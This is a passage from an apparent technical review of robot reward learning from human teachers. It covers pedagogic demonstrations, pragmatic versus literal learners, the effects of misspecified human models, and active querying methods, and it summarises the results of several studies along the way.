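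Another reviewer suspected that showing might just be more erratic behaviour, which any model with enough randomness could fit. The published paper addresses this by fitting both models to both groups. The ordinary planning model, whose randomness could be adjusted to match the data, was the better fit for the performers, and the showing model was the better fit for the people who were showing. The showing model had an advantage because it has four adjustable parameters and the planning model has only one. But it had the same advantage with the performers and still fitted them less well, which suggests that flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

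Ho and colleagues also ran the human routes through a standard IRL algorithm, which does not assume that the demonstrator is teaching. It recovered the true weights better from showing than from performing, though the paper only plots this gain and doesn't state its size. The researchers had allowed only the goal tile to have a positive weight. Without that restriction, a literal learner might have inferred a positive weight for orange tiles when a person kept returning to one. This risk matters when deciding whether a learner should assume it is being taught.

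### Teaching a robot what a house is

People look less impressive when compared with the best possible teacher. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people used coloured paper shapes to teach a humanoid robot the concept "house". A house was a pink triangle on top of a square of any colour, and both pieces could be any size. Participants laid out two pieces and either told the robot whether they formed a house or asked the robot whether they did.

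This is a yes-or-no rule with three relevant features out of six, so Goldman and Kearns's formula gives a minimum of five examples. The best teacher does the following:

1. Show a house. This leaves 64 possible rules.
2. Show another house in which all three irrelevant features have changed. This leaves 8.
3. Show three figures that aren't houses, each differing from a house in one relevant feature. Each halves the number of rules, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1.

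Of the 24 people, 22 began with a house. But only two showed a second house that differed in all three irrelevant features at once, and only about a third of the negative examples were as informative as they could have been. Six people taught the robot exactly the right rule, but they needed 10.7 examples on average, about twice the minimum. Ten people stopped while the robot still misclassified some figures.

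Cakmak and Thomaz then tried to improve how people taught a simulated version of the robot. Twenty people first taught it "house" without advice. Before they taught it "ice cream", the researchers asked half of them to use as few examples and questions as possible, and explained the best strategy to the other half.

Asking people to be efficient hardly changed the kind of examples they gave. Some stopped too early, and only two of the ten taught the exact rule. Explaining the strategy worked better for positive examples than for negative ones. Seven of ten people managed to change everything irrelevant at once, but many of them then gave negative examples that changed the same feature again to a new value, which taught the robot nothing. Three people taught the exact rule, and only one did it in five examples.

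Even so, incomplete use of the strategy saved effort. Among the people whose robot learned to classify everything correctly, those who knew the strategy needed 3.1 examples and questions on average, against 7.3 for those who had only tried to be quick. They thought longer about each step, 18 seconds instead of 11, but by Cakmak and Thomaz's estimate they still finished sooner, in 56 seconds instead of 80. The groups were small, and these averages leave out the people whose robot never learned to classify everything correctly.

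### Choosing where to start

"House" is a simple rule, but Cakmak and Lopes ran a similar test with reward functions in 2012. They recruited 80 people online and used the same two maps on which they had tested their volume-based algorithm. When a participant clicked on a square, the program drew the best route from there, and she could either submit it as a demonstration or click somewhere else. Nobody could perform the task badly, so the study measured only how well people chose starting points.

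Half of the participants read only an instruction to pick the most informative paths. The others also got advice to show the robot every type of terrain and to demonstrate choices between several good options. The researchers based this advice on what they saw their algorithm do, and it was the same for all four tasks. Each cell in the table covers ten people, and uncertainty is the average share of possible weights that their demonstrations did not rule out.

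| Task | Best possible choice, no advice | Best possible choice, advice | Uncertainty, no advice | Uncertainty, advice | Uncertainty, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Dark terrain costs ten times more | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Two equal treasures | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| One treasure worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

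Without advice, 5 of 40 people taught as well as the algorithm. They didn't get there by luck. One described trying "to involve as many crossroads as possible", which is close to the algorithm's own principle. With advice, the number rose to 17 of 40. The drop in uncertainty is statistically significant only for the second task, although the third and fourth come close (p = 0.07 and 0.06). (The paper's text names the third task as the significant one, but its own test results point to the second.)

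All five spontaneous successes came from the tasks in which the two options were worth the same. In those tasks, the most informative starting point is halfway between the options, and people can see it on the map. In the other two tasks, people have to work it out. Nobody did so without advice, but 7 of 20 did with it.

Many of the mistakes came from plausible ideas about teaching. Some participants assumed that the longest route must be the most informative, or tried to include obstacles. Others started very close to the goal or gave too few demonstrations. But some imperfect choices were still reasonable. On the second task, three more people who had received advice started a few squares away from the best point, and their routes still passed through the junction that mattered.

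We can't tell from these figures how much reward the robot would have lost through people's choices, because they measure uncertainty as volume, which has the weaknesses that Brown and Niekum later identified.

### Judging what the robot has learned

A teacher also has to know when a robot has seen enough examples. A human pupil would show confusion or understanding by frowning or nodding. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, note that people find it very hard to judge when a robot needs more examples because they typically can't see what it has already learned.

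Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, proposed two measures of teaching. A teacher's *efficacy* is the share of situations in which the robot succeeds after the lesson, and her *efficiency* is that share divided by the number of demonstrations. Apart from plain errors, they distinguish two ways to fail. A teacher may overestimate what the robot has learned and leave some situations uncovered, or underestimate it and give demonstrations that add almost nothing.

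In Sena and Howard's first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small arm through a flat maze so that it would learn to reach the exit from anywhere in a starting zone. The robot copied and generalised their movements without inferring a reward. Median efficiency was 7.6% when people had to judge the robot's progress for themselves, and 13.4% when a screen showed them after every demonstration which starting points the robot could now handle. Sena and Howard call this an improvement of about 180%, but it is an increase of 76%. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next did not significantly improve efficiency further.

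Without the screen, people tended to stop too soon. Seven taught fairly well, and most of the others taught badly. With the screen, everyone came close to full coverage. The paper doesn't report varying the order of the conditions, so practice may explain part of the gain.

The second experiment took place at a plant nursery, where 36 workers taught a full-sized robot arm to remove plants from a tray of 100. One group got no feedback during the lesson. Another watched the robot repeat each demonstration. A third watched it try the four corners and the centre of the tray after each demonstration, and a fourth could test it on any plant they liked.

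| Feedback | Average efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Uncovered plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| Repeats of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Corners and centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |
| Plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |

The workers knew the job well but weren't efficient teachers. Being free to test the robot didn't help much either, probably because they didn't know which tests would reveal whether it could generalise. With five well-spread tests, they wasted almost no demonstrations.

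But the group with the highest efficiency left about 31% of plants uncovered, compared with 18% for the group without feedback, if the totals in the last column cover all 27 lessons each group gave. Each test run took about 25 seconds and each lesson lasted at most 15 minutes, so people who had to watch five runs after every demonstration had less time to teach. Efficiency is divided by the number of demonstrations, so a lesson with few demonstrations can score higher even when the robot learns less from it.

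### Training the teacher

More recent studies have looked at whether people still teach well once the help is gone. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, asked novices to score eight movements of a robot arm, which then learned from the scores. Ten people practised with the ideal score displayed next to their own, and ten without it.

After the guided practice, people's scoring errors fell by 83% on the task they had practised, reaching for a point, and by 64% on a new one, reaching for a line. The control group didn't improve significantly on either task. The robot's own error fell by 89% on the practised task (p = 0.013). On the new task it fell by 70%, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

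These participants scored movements that someone else had selected, so they learned to give accurate answers rather than to choose informative examples. The transfer was also between similar tasks, which used the same scale and the same penalty for large movements. Novices could hardly have guessed this penalty, which gave the lowest possible score to an action that reached the target in one big move. The practice may have taught them this scoring rule more than a general skill.

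Hou, Eiben and colleagues (2025) studied the choice of examples in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*. Twenty-six people taught a simulated arm to push a cube past an obstacle. They gave ten demonstrations from starting positions they chose, ten from positions the robot requested, and then ten more from positions they chose. For half of the people, the robot's requests moved gradually from easy positions to hard ones. For the others, it requested the positions where it was most uncertain.

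The success rate of a robot trained on people's own choices rose by a median of 0.15 after the easy-to-hard requests, compared with a median change of zero after the other requests. About 54% of the easy-to-hard group said they now chose increasingly difficult positions, and a robot trained on the group's choices also did better on a new task with a second obstacle. But each group's choices were used to train a different learning algorithm, and the comparison group's algorithm had done poorly on this task even with an expert's demonstrations. The lack of improvement in that group may therefore be due more to the algorithm than to the teachers. The robot was also learning a policy by trial and error from a known reward, and starting with easy cases helps that kind of learning in ways that may not apply to IRL.

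### How both findings can hold

Ho and colleagues compared people who were teaching with people who were only performing the task. Cakmak's two studies had no such performing group and compared teachers with an optimum, so low scores in those studies don't contradict the evidence that people adjust their behaviour to teach.

The showing model can put both results on one scale. For people who were showing in the tile experiment, the best-fitting α was 1 for five of the eight reward functions. In the example with the orange tile, a teacher with α = 1 crosses a safe tile 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a performer and 100% for a perfect teacher. In the goal experiment, people took the clearer route about 61% of the time when they were showing and 35% when they were not. In both experiments, people gave more informative demonstrations when they were showing, but these were still much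 less informative than a perfect teacher's. The fitted values are only a rough guide because α can trade off against the model's other parameters.

The tasks also required different things of the teachers. Ho and colleagues' participants had just been learners themselves, on the same eight reward functions, so they knew what a watcher would be unsure about. Extra steps carried no penalty, and participants could see at once which colours they hadn't visited yet. The participants who taught "house" had to keep track of dozens of rules that the robot might still be considering, and those who chose starting points on the map had to find where two costs balanced. People seem to teach well when they can imagine what the learner is unsure about, but badly when they would have to calculate it. No experiment has tested this explanation on its own, but it fits the finding that advice helped most on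 the tasks with unequal costs.

What counts as good teaching also depends on the learner's assumptions. A learner that allows for mistakes becomes more certain each time its teacher steps back onto the orange tile. The robot that learned "house" gained nothing from seeing the same figure twice, and Sena and Howard count near-repeats as a failure. Repetition helps human pupils, who forget and miss the point, so a person who repeats herself to a robot may be following a habit that works well with people.

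## What does a learner gain or risk by assuming it is being taught?

A literal learner assumes that the teacher is simply performing the task when she shows it a route. A *pragmatic learner* assumes that she chose the route to inform it, so it also considers the routes she could have shown but didn't. The name comes from the study of language. When a helpful speaker says that some of the guests have left, we infer that not all of them have, because she would have said "all" if they had.

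### Learning from what the teacher left out

To build a pragmatic learner, we put the showing model into Bayes' rule in place of the performer's probabilities:

P_prag(R | j) = P_show(j | R) P(R) / Σ_R′ P_show(j | R′) P(R′)

In the example with the orange tile, a teacher with α = 5 avoids a safe tile only 0.8% of the time and a dangerous one almost always. If she avoids the tile, the pragmatic learner's belief that it is safe becomes

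0.0078 / (0.0078 + 0.9999) = 0.008

| Learner | Belief in "safe" after a crossing | Belief in "safe" after a detour |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Pragmatic, expects α = 1 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Pragmatic, expects α = 5 | more than 0.999 | 0.008 |

The pragmatic learner infers so much from the detour because a good teacher would have crossed the tile, if it were safe, to show that it was. The learner gains little if it expects a weak teacher. With α = 1, after seeing a crossing, it is even slightly less sure than a literal learner that the tile is safe, because such a teacher sometimes walks over dangerous tiles.

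The reduction in examples can be much larger when there are many possible goals. In the dishwasher example, a literal learner needed twenty examples to learn that everything may go in. Suppose the teacher instead holds up one plate, says yes, and stops. If the copper pan had to stay out, she would have held up the pan and said no, because that would have settled the matter. The same reasoning applies to every other dish, so a pragmatic learner can conclude from the single plate that everything may go in. Brown and Niekum cite work in learning theory that proves dramatic reductions of this kind for learners that anticipate a helpful teacher.

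### An algorithm that expects informative demonstrations

To use the showing formula, a learner has to consider every route the teacher could have taken under every possible reward. Brown and Niekum's *Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL* (BIO-IRL) compares her demonstrations with just one ideal lesson for each reward. For a candidate reward R, it works like this:

1. Run SCOT to find the demonstrations that an ideal teacher with reward R would give, and keep as many of them as the real teacher gave.
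2. Score both sets by how closely their half-space constraints line up with the boundaries of the behavioural equivalence class for R.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two scores, called the *information gap*.

The likelihood of the demonstrations D is then

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(D, R)) · Π P(a | s, R)

The product on the right is ordinary Bayesian IRL. The factor in front of it penalises rewards under which D would have been an odd choice of lesson. λ represents the learner's confidence that it has a good teacher. When λ = 0, the algorithm reduces to ordinary Bayesian IRL.

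Brown and Niekum illustrate the gain with a row of orange, white and black cells and a single demonstration. Several policies fit the demonstration, and ordinary Bayesian IRL assigns the same likelihood to the rewards behind all of them. BIO-IRL, which assumes it is being taught, favours rewards under which orange and black are equally good and both better than white. If the teacher had liked black best, her most informative demonstration would have started at the far left and gone all the way to the right, and she didn't give that one.

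BIO-IRL was also tested on a simulated table, where the robot had to move a ball into one of four corner bins. For each of 50 random rewards, SCOT supplied demonstrations one at a time. BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL, though the paper shows the difference only in a plot. The learner's assumption about its teacher was exactly right here, because SCOT was both the actual teacher and the learner's model of its teacher.

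### A robot that helps in the kitchen

In CIRL, the human and robot can act side by side, without a separate lesson. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, worked out a pragmatic solution for this case. Their simulated human chooses actions by the total reward she expects the pair to earn, with some noise:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

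Here b is the robot's belief about her goal. Q includes everything the robot will do after updating b, so an action that informs the robot gets a higher Q. The robot uses the same formula as its likelihood in Bayes' rule. This is circular because Q depends on how the robot updates b, and the update depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues therefore solve the game backwards from the last step to find a Q and an update rule that are consistent with each other.

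The test task is making a meal. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toast. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. In one scenario, the human wants soup and the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. She acts the same way whether the robot is pragmatic or literal, and on her second turn she waits. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so she must want soup. A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, and it never works out that she wants soup.

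With four recipes, each equally likely at the start, the pairs cooked the right meal this often:

| Simulated human | Performing human, literal robot | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Less noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Never errs | 71% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot gains almost nothing from a very noisy human, because it can't tell a deliberate wait from an accidental one. In the last column of the table, the human also plans for how the robot will interpret her actions, so some of the improvement may come from her teaching and not from the robot's interpretation.

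### Conventions and private codes

More than one convention can work between a teacher and a pragmatic learner. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human presses a red or a blue button to tell a robot whether to pick up a red or a blue object. The obvious convention is that each button stands for the object of the same color, but the reverse works just as well if both players expect it. People tend to settle on the most salient option, which economists call a *focal point*, and a robot that settles on the other one will pick up the wrong object every time.

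If teacher and learner may agree on anything in advance, they can use a code instead of teaching. In the tile experiment, they could number the eight possible reward functions, and the teacher could pace back and forth on white tiles as many times as the correct function's number before heading for the goal. One demonstration would then identify any of the eight, even if the teacher never went near a coloured tile. Every class of rules would have a teaching dimension of one under this method.

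Such a code has to be ruled out for the result to count as teaching, because all the information is in the codebook and the route contains no evidence about the tiles. Somebody would have to list the goals beforehand and give the list to both the person and the robot, and then the person could simply type in the number. Anyone who didn't know the code couldn't teach the robot, because it would still interpret her ordinary steps as numbers.

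Goldman and Kearns's rule against codes is too strict for pragmatic learning, because it would also forbid the conclusion from the single plate. The showing model has a milder safeguard. Its teacher starts from what a literal learner would believe, and its pragmatic learner reasons about that teacher. A literal learner already takes a crossing as evidence that the tile is safe, so this reasoning can't arrive at a convention in which a crossing means danger. We can also test for a code by giving the same demonstrations to a literal learner. If the demonstrations contain real evidence, the literal learner should benefit too, as the IRL algorithm did when Ho and colleagues gave it routes from people who were showing.

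### When the person was only performing

Suppose the orange tile is safe and the woman is just walking to the goal, going round the tile half the time for no particular reason. When she does go round it, a pragmatic learner that expects α = 5 becomes 99% certain that the tile is dangerous, while a literal learner puts the probability at 66%. In the dishwasher example, someone who is just putting a plate away isn't trying to show anything about the copper pan, but a pragmatic learner that took this for a lesson would put the pan in as well.

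The opposite mistake, taking a teacher's actions literally, is milder. A literal learner that watches a teacher avoid a dangerous tile is only 66% sure that the tile is dangerous, when it could be 99% sure.

Overconfidence does no harm if the robot only has to guess which is more likely, because both learners guess "dangerous" after a detour. It matters when the stakes are uneven. Say the robot later finds a shortcut over an orange tile that gains 6 points if orange is safe and loses 2 if it is dangerous. Crossing pays whenever the belief in "safe" is above 25%. The literal robot therefore always crosses, and the pragmatic robot crosses only if it saw her cross. If the tile is safe half the time, their average scores are:

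| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Performer | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| Teacher with α = 5 | 2.00 | 2.98 |

### Why literal reading is more robust

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* proves that the same ordering holds in every game in which the human and robot share a payoff. Write U(H, R) for that payoff, which can be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Define two humans and two robots:

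- H₀ is a performer.
- R₀ is the literal robot, the best response to H₀.
- H₁ is a teacher, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
- R₁ is the pragmatic robot, the best response to H₁.

The theorem is that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each inequality has a short proof. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better than R₁ with her. By definition, H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better than R₀ with her. The proof holds even if the teacher is imperfect or irrational, as long as she does better than she would by just performing the task.

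Milli and Dragan conclude that a pragmatic robot with a performer always does worse than a literal robot with a teacher, though the inequalities also allow a tie. This comparison changes both the human and the robot, but a designer can choose only the robot, so the useful consequence for her is about each robot's worst case. With these two humans, the literal robot's lowest payoff is U(H₀, R₀), and the pragmatic robot's is U(H₀, R₁), which is never higher.

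The theorem doesn't establish which robot is better on average. In the shortcut game, the pragmatic robot gains 0.98 with a teacher and loses 0.55 with a performer, so it is the better choice if more than about 36% of people are teaching.

### The test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then used the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. A literal robot and a pragmatic robot each had to guess which of the eight reward functions was true. The pragmatic robot used a later version of the showing model, in which the teacher's reward is her own points plus a bonus for every increase in a literal robot's belief in the true reward function. The model used the parameters that had best matched people's behaviour.

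As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with performers than the literal robot did with teachers. But the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with teachers. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the theorem predicts that the pragmatic robot will do at least as well. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model, the pragmatic robot did better, so the problem was how real teachers differ from the model.

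One difference is that some of the teachers hardly taught. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach, while the performing model was the better fit for 89.7% of the performers. In a simulation where only 70% of teachers followed the teaching model, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed.

People may also mix teaching and performing within a single walk. Milli and Dragan modelled this by drawing each step from the teaching model with some probability and from the performing model otherwise. A probability of one half fitted the teachers best overall, and mixing even 1% of either model into the other fitted far better than using the other alone. The pragmatic robot was 97% accurate when every simulated teacher had a probability of one half. It was 90% accurate when the probability was set separately for each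 person, since some people taught at nearly every step and others at almost none.

These drops explain only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must therefore also depart from the model in other ways that hurt a pragmatic robot more than a literal one, and Milli and Dragan couldn't identify them. Their evidence comes from one small task and one model of teaching, so a better model might change the outcome.

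### How much a wrong model of the human matters

A robot that mistakes a performer for a teacher has a wrong model of the person. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much wrong models in general can distort the inferred reward. They measure a model's error by the KL divergence between what the person does and what the robot expects.

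In the worst case, a tiny error in the robot's model of a person can make its inference badly wrong. The proof uses a hypothetical person with a quirk. If she has one particular goal, she strongly favours exactly the actions the robot saw, and otherwise she behaves as the model predicts. When actions are continuous, the quirk can cover such a narrow range that it hardly changes her overall behaviour. But a robot that doesn't know about the quirk can infer a reward that is very far from her true one.

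Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match the robot's data so precisely. Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result:

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(person ‖ model)]

θ* denotes the true reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones. The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Under this assumption, halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the reward. The analysis also assumes that the behaviour has only one best explanation, so it does not address the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described.

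They checked the relationship with demonstrators who were not teaching. Some were simulated, and were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip. The others were ten people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the robot's model of the pilot changed from near-perfect to more like these players, its estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved.

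Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't apply to a tile that is simply safe or dangerous, but we can still compute their measure of model error, the KL divergence, for it. When the tile is safe, the divergence is 1.74 if a robot mistakes a performer for a teacher with α = 5, and 0.65 if it mistakes that teacher for a performer. KL divergence is large when a model gives a very low probability to something that often happens. The teaching model gives a detour around a safe tile a probability of 0.8%, but performers make that detour half the time. The performing model spreads its probabilities more evenly, so it never gives such a low probability to something a teacher often does.

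*Human irrationality* (2021) found that a wrong model of a person can harm a robot's inferences more than the person's biases do. The robot could often infer a simulated person's reward well when it knew what kind of bias she had, but it did much worse when it assumed ordinary noisy rationality instead. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a bigger one. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

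### Working out whether she is teaching

A robot can allow for both possibilities instead of assuming one. If it thinks the woman is equally likely to be teaching (with α = 5) or performing, a detour lowers its belief in "safe" to 0.21. If it is 90% sure that she is teaching, its belief falls to 0.05. Both figures are much less extreme than 0.008, so even a little doubt about whether she is teaching keeps the robot from becoming nearly certain.

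A teacher's behaviour can also reveal that she is teaching. In the tile experiment, for example, the people who retraced their steps were mostly those who were showing. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) describes a simple way to detect teaching in a game where a tutor picks coloured balls. Purple balls are the most common, so a tutor who rarely picks them is probably avoiding them on purpose. After five improbable demonstrations in a row, the learner treats the pattern as deliberate and infers that purple balls don't matter for the goal.

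This didn't rescue the pragmatic robot in Milli and Dragan's test. They gave it the mixture of teaching and performing, which predicted people's steps much better than either model alone, but its guesses about the reward got no better. Their explanation is that predicting behaviour and inferring goals are different tasks. They give an example with nine people, restated here with routes:

| Goal | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
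|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 people | 1 person | – |
| B | – | 2 people | 4 people |

Two models agree about the people with goal A. For goal B, the first model says that a third take route 2 and two thirds take route 3, exactly as observed. The second model has these shares the wrong way round, so it makes the observed routes only a quarter as likely. But only people with goal B take route 3, so a robot can identify their goal without knowing how popular the route is. The robot is only unsure about people on route 2. If it considers both goals equally likely beforehand, the first model gives them even odds, and the second gives goal B two thirds, which matches the data. The second model therefore gives the true goals a higher probability overall, 0.148 against 0.125. (The paper prints a wrong exponent for the second model, which would reverse the result.)

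The example depends on the robot's prior being wrong, since six of the nine people had goal B. With the right prior, the first model would do better on both measures. The general point still holds for imperfect models, because a model can predict better by capturing details that don't help distinguish one goal from another.

### Clearer inference without a model of the teacher

A learner can also improve its inferences without assuming anything about the teacher's intentions. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, had one simulated robot arm teach another to arrange three blocks. If the red and green blocks are together and the goal is to put blue next to green, an ordinary teacher moves blue next to them, which leaves unclear whether the goal involved red. A better teacher moves green away from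 red and over to blue.

The learner works out the goal from how likely its own policy would be to produce the same movements for each one. What they call a pragmatic learner gets an extra reward in practice when its own movements reveal which goal it was pursuing. This makes its policy more distinctive for each goal, and so a better key to the teacher's movements. With 100 demonstrations for each of 35 goals, the results were:

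| Teacher | Learner | Goals inferred correctly | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 30.9% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% |
| Informative | Literal | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Informative | Pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% |

The pragmatic learner did much better than the literal learner even with a teacher that didn't try to be clear. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's theorem, because the pragmatic learner never assumes that it has a good teacher. Its advantage with an ordinary teacher nearly disappeared with 1,000 demonstrations per goal, when it inferred 76.0% of goals correctly and the literal learner inferred 75.3%. The teacher also told the learner after each demonstration whether its guess was right, which is far more help than a person is likely to give.

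### Performance or control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a different argument for the pragmatic robot. In their block-building game, if a literal robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to the shape with both new blocks at the side, it always builds the more likely shape, which has a block on top, whatever the human does.

A pragmatic robot assumes that the human anticipates how a literal robot would respond. If she wanted the likely shape, she would start with the top block, since a block at the side would leave a literal robot less sure what to do next. The pragmatic robot therefore infers from a block at the side that she wants the unlikely shape. In practice it always puts its own block at the side, and her block decides which shape they build.

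Suppose 20% of people want the unlikely shape. The literal robot builds the right shape for the other 80%. The pragmatic robot builds the right shape for everyone if they all signal as it expects. If nobody does, half of the people who want the likely shape start at the side and get the wrong one, so the robot succeeds only 60% of the time. The literal robot is again the safer choice by this measure.

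But the literal robot fails the same 20% of people every time, and nothing they do with their block can change its conclusion. Someone the pragmatic robot misunderstands can start with the top block next time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this makes the pragmatic robot easier to control even when its model of people is inaccurate. People benefit only if they notice the mistake and work out what behavior the model assumes.

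A person's behaviour may change as she gains experience with the robot. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling people's errors assumes a person's policy stays fixed, and studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning. The assumption also fails when a person starts to teach only after the robot has made a mistake.

The robot could also ask her whether she is teaching. In the shortcut game, if half of all people are teaching, a robot that knew which ones were would score 2.49 on average, compared with 2.21 for the better of the two fixed robots. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than about 0.27 points. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) takes up a broader kind of question, using targeted explanations to recover from a misaligned reward. But a yes would not make it safe to rely on the teaching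 model. The participants in the showing group knew they were supposed to teach, and the pragmatic robot still learned no more from them than the literal one did.

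## Should the teacher or the learner choose the next example?

In *active reward learning*, the robot chooses the next example by asking the person about the task. It may pick a situation and ask what she would do there, or show her two routes and ask which is better. She no longer has to work out which examples would be informative, but the robot has to choose its questions without knowing what she wants.

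### Asking what she would do

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for picking situations. The robot starts with a few demonstrations and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw many reward functions from its current beliefs and compute the policy for each.
2. In every state, measure how much these policies disagree about what to do.
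3. Ask the teacher what she would do in the state with the most disagreement.
4. Update its beliefs with her answer.

The measure of disagreement is *entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of policies that choose each action. If half of the policies go left and half go right, the entropy is 1 bit. If they split 90 to 10, it is 0.47, and if they all agree, it is zero. (Lopes and colleagues use a more elaborate version that also handles policies with random choices.)

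They measure disagreement between policies because uncertainty about the reward doesn't always affect what the robot should do. In a corridor with only one way to go, every reward function leads to the same action, so the robot would learn nothing from the teacher's answer there.

But entropy doesn't measure how much reward a wrong choice would lose. Suppose the robot has drawn 100 reward functions, 90 with a rug weight of −4 and ten with −100. In the room where the way round takes twelve squares, 90 policies cross the rug and ten go round, so the entropy is 0.47. In the hall, the policies split evenly between two routes whose rewards never differ by more than one point. The entropy there is 1, so the robot asks about the hall. Yet a wrong choice in the hall loses at most one point, while crossing the rug loses 190 if its weight is −100.

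Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose questions by risk. For each state, the robot computes the regret of its current best policy under every reward function it has drawn, sorts the results, and takes a high one, such as the 95th out of 100, as the *value at risk*. They also add a margin for sampling error. The robot asks about the state with the highest value at risk, and stops asking once the value is below a chosen limit in every state. In the example, the value is 190 for the rug and at most 1 for the hall, so the robot asks about the rug.

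On simulated 8×8 grids with 48 features, this rule reduced regret faster than the entropy rule. Brown and colleagues also tried a version in which the robot shows a route from the riskiest state and the person marks its good and bad parts, so she only has to recognise good behaviour rather than produce it. The robot learned more from each question of this kind when an older method picked the routes by information gain, but that method took 866 seconds to choose each route, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk rule.

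### Asking which route is better

Some behaviour is difficult to demonstrate. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of moving a robot arm with many joints and driving aggressively. People also find it hard to score a route with a number, so the paper's robot shows two routes and asks which one the person prefers. It picks the pair whose answer should remove the most volume from the space of possible reward weights. In a driving simulation, the robot learned faster this way than when it did not actively choose the pairs.

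Volume can be a misleading measure for a learner as well as a teacher. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that no question scores higher on this measure than a choice between two identical routes. The person picks each route half the time whatever her weights are, so her answer halves the probability of every weight vector. This counts as removing half the volume, but the robot's beliefs are unchanged once it rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Choosing questions by volume works in practice because the search usually finds a different question.

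Even when the routes differ, the rule may choose a pair that nobody can tell apart. If a robot thinks the right speed is anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, the question that best divides the range is whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the largest *information gain*:

gain = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)]

H stands for entropy. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what she will say. The second measures how unsure she would be about her own answer, averaged over the weights she might have. Two identical routes score 1 − 1 = 0. If half of the possible weights clearly favour one route and half clearly favour the other, the pair scores 1 − 0 = 1.

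How much the robot learns from a question depends heavily on the teacher's accuracy. If the question divides the possibilities evenly and she answers correctly 90% of the time, the robot gains 0.53 bits of information. If she is right only 55% of the time, it gains less than 0.01 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in a mixed order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage, using the same design.

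The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. The designer sets a minimum expected information gain for each question, based on, for example, how long it takes to answer, and the robot stops when no question meets its minimum. The robot doesn't need to look further ahead, because a question is never expected to provide more information later than it would now. If no single question is worth asking now, no series of questions is either.

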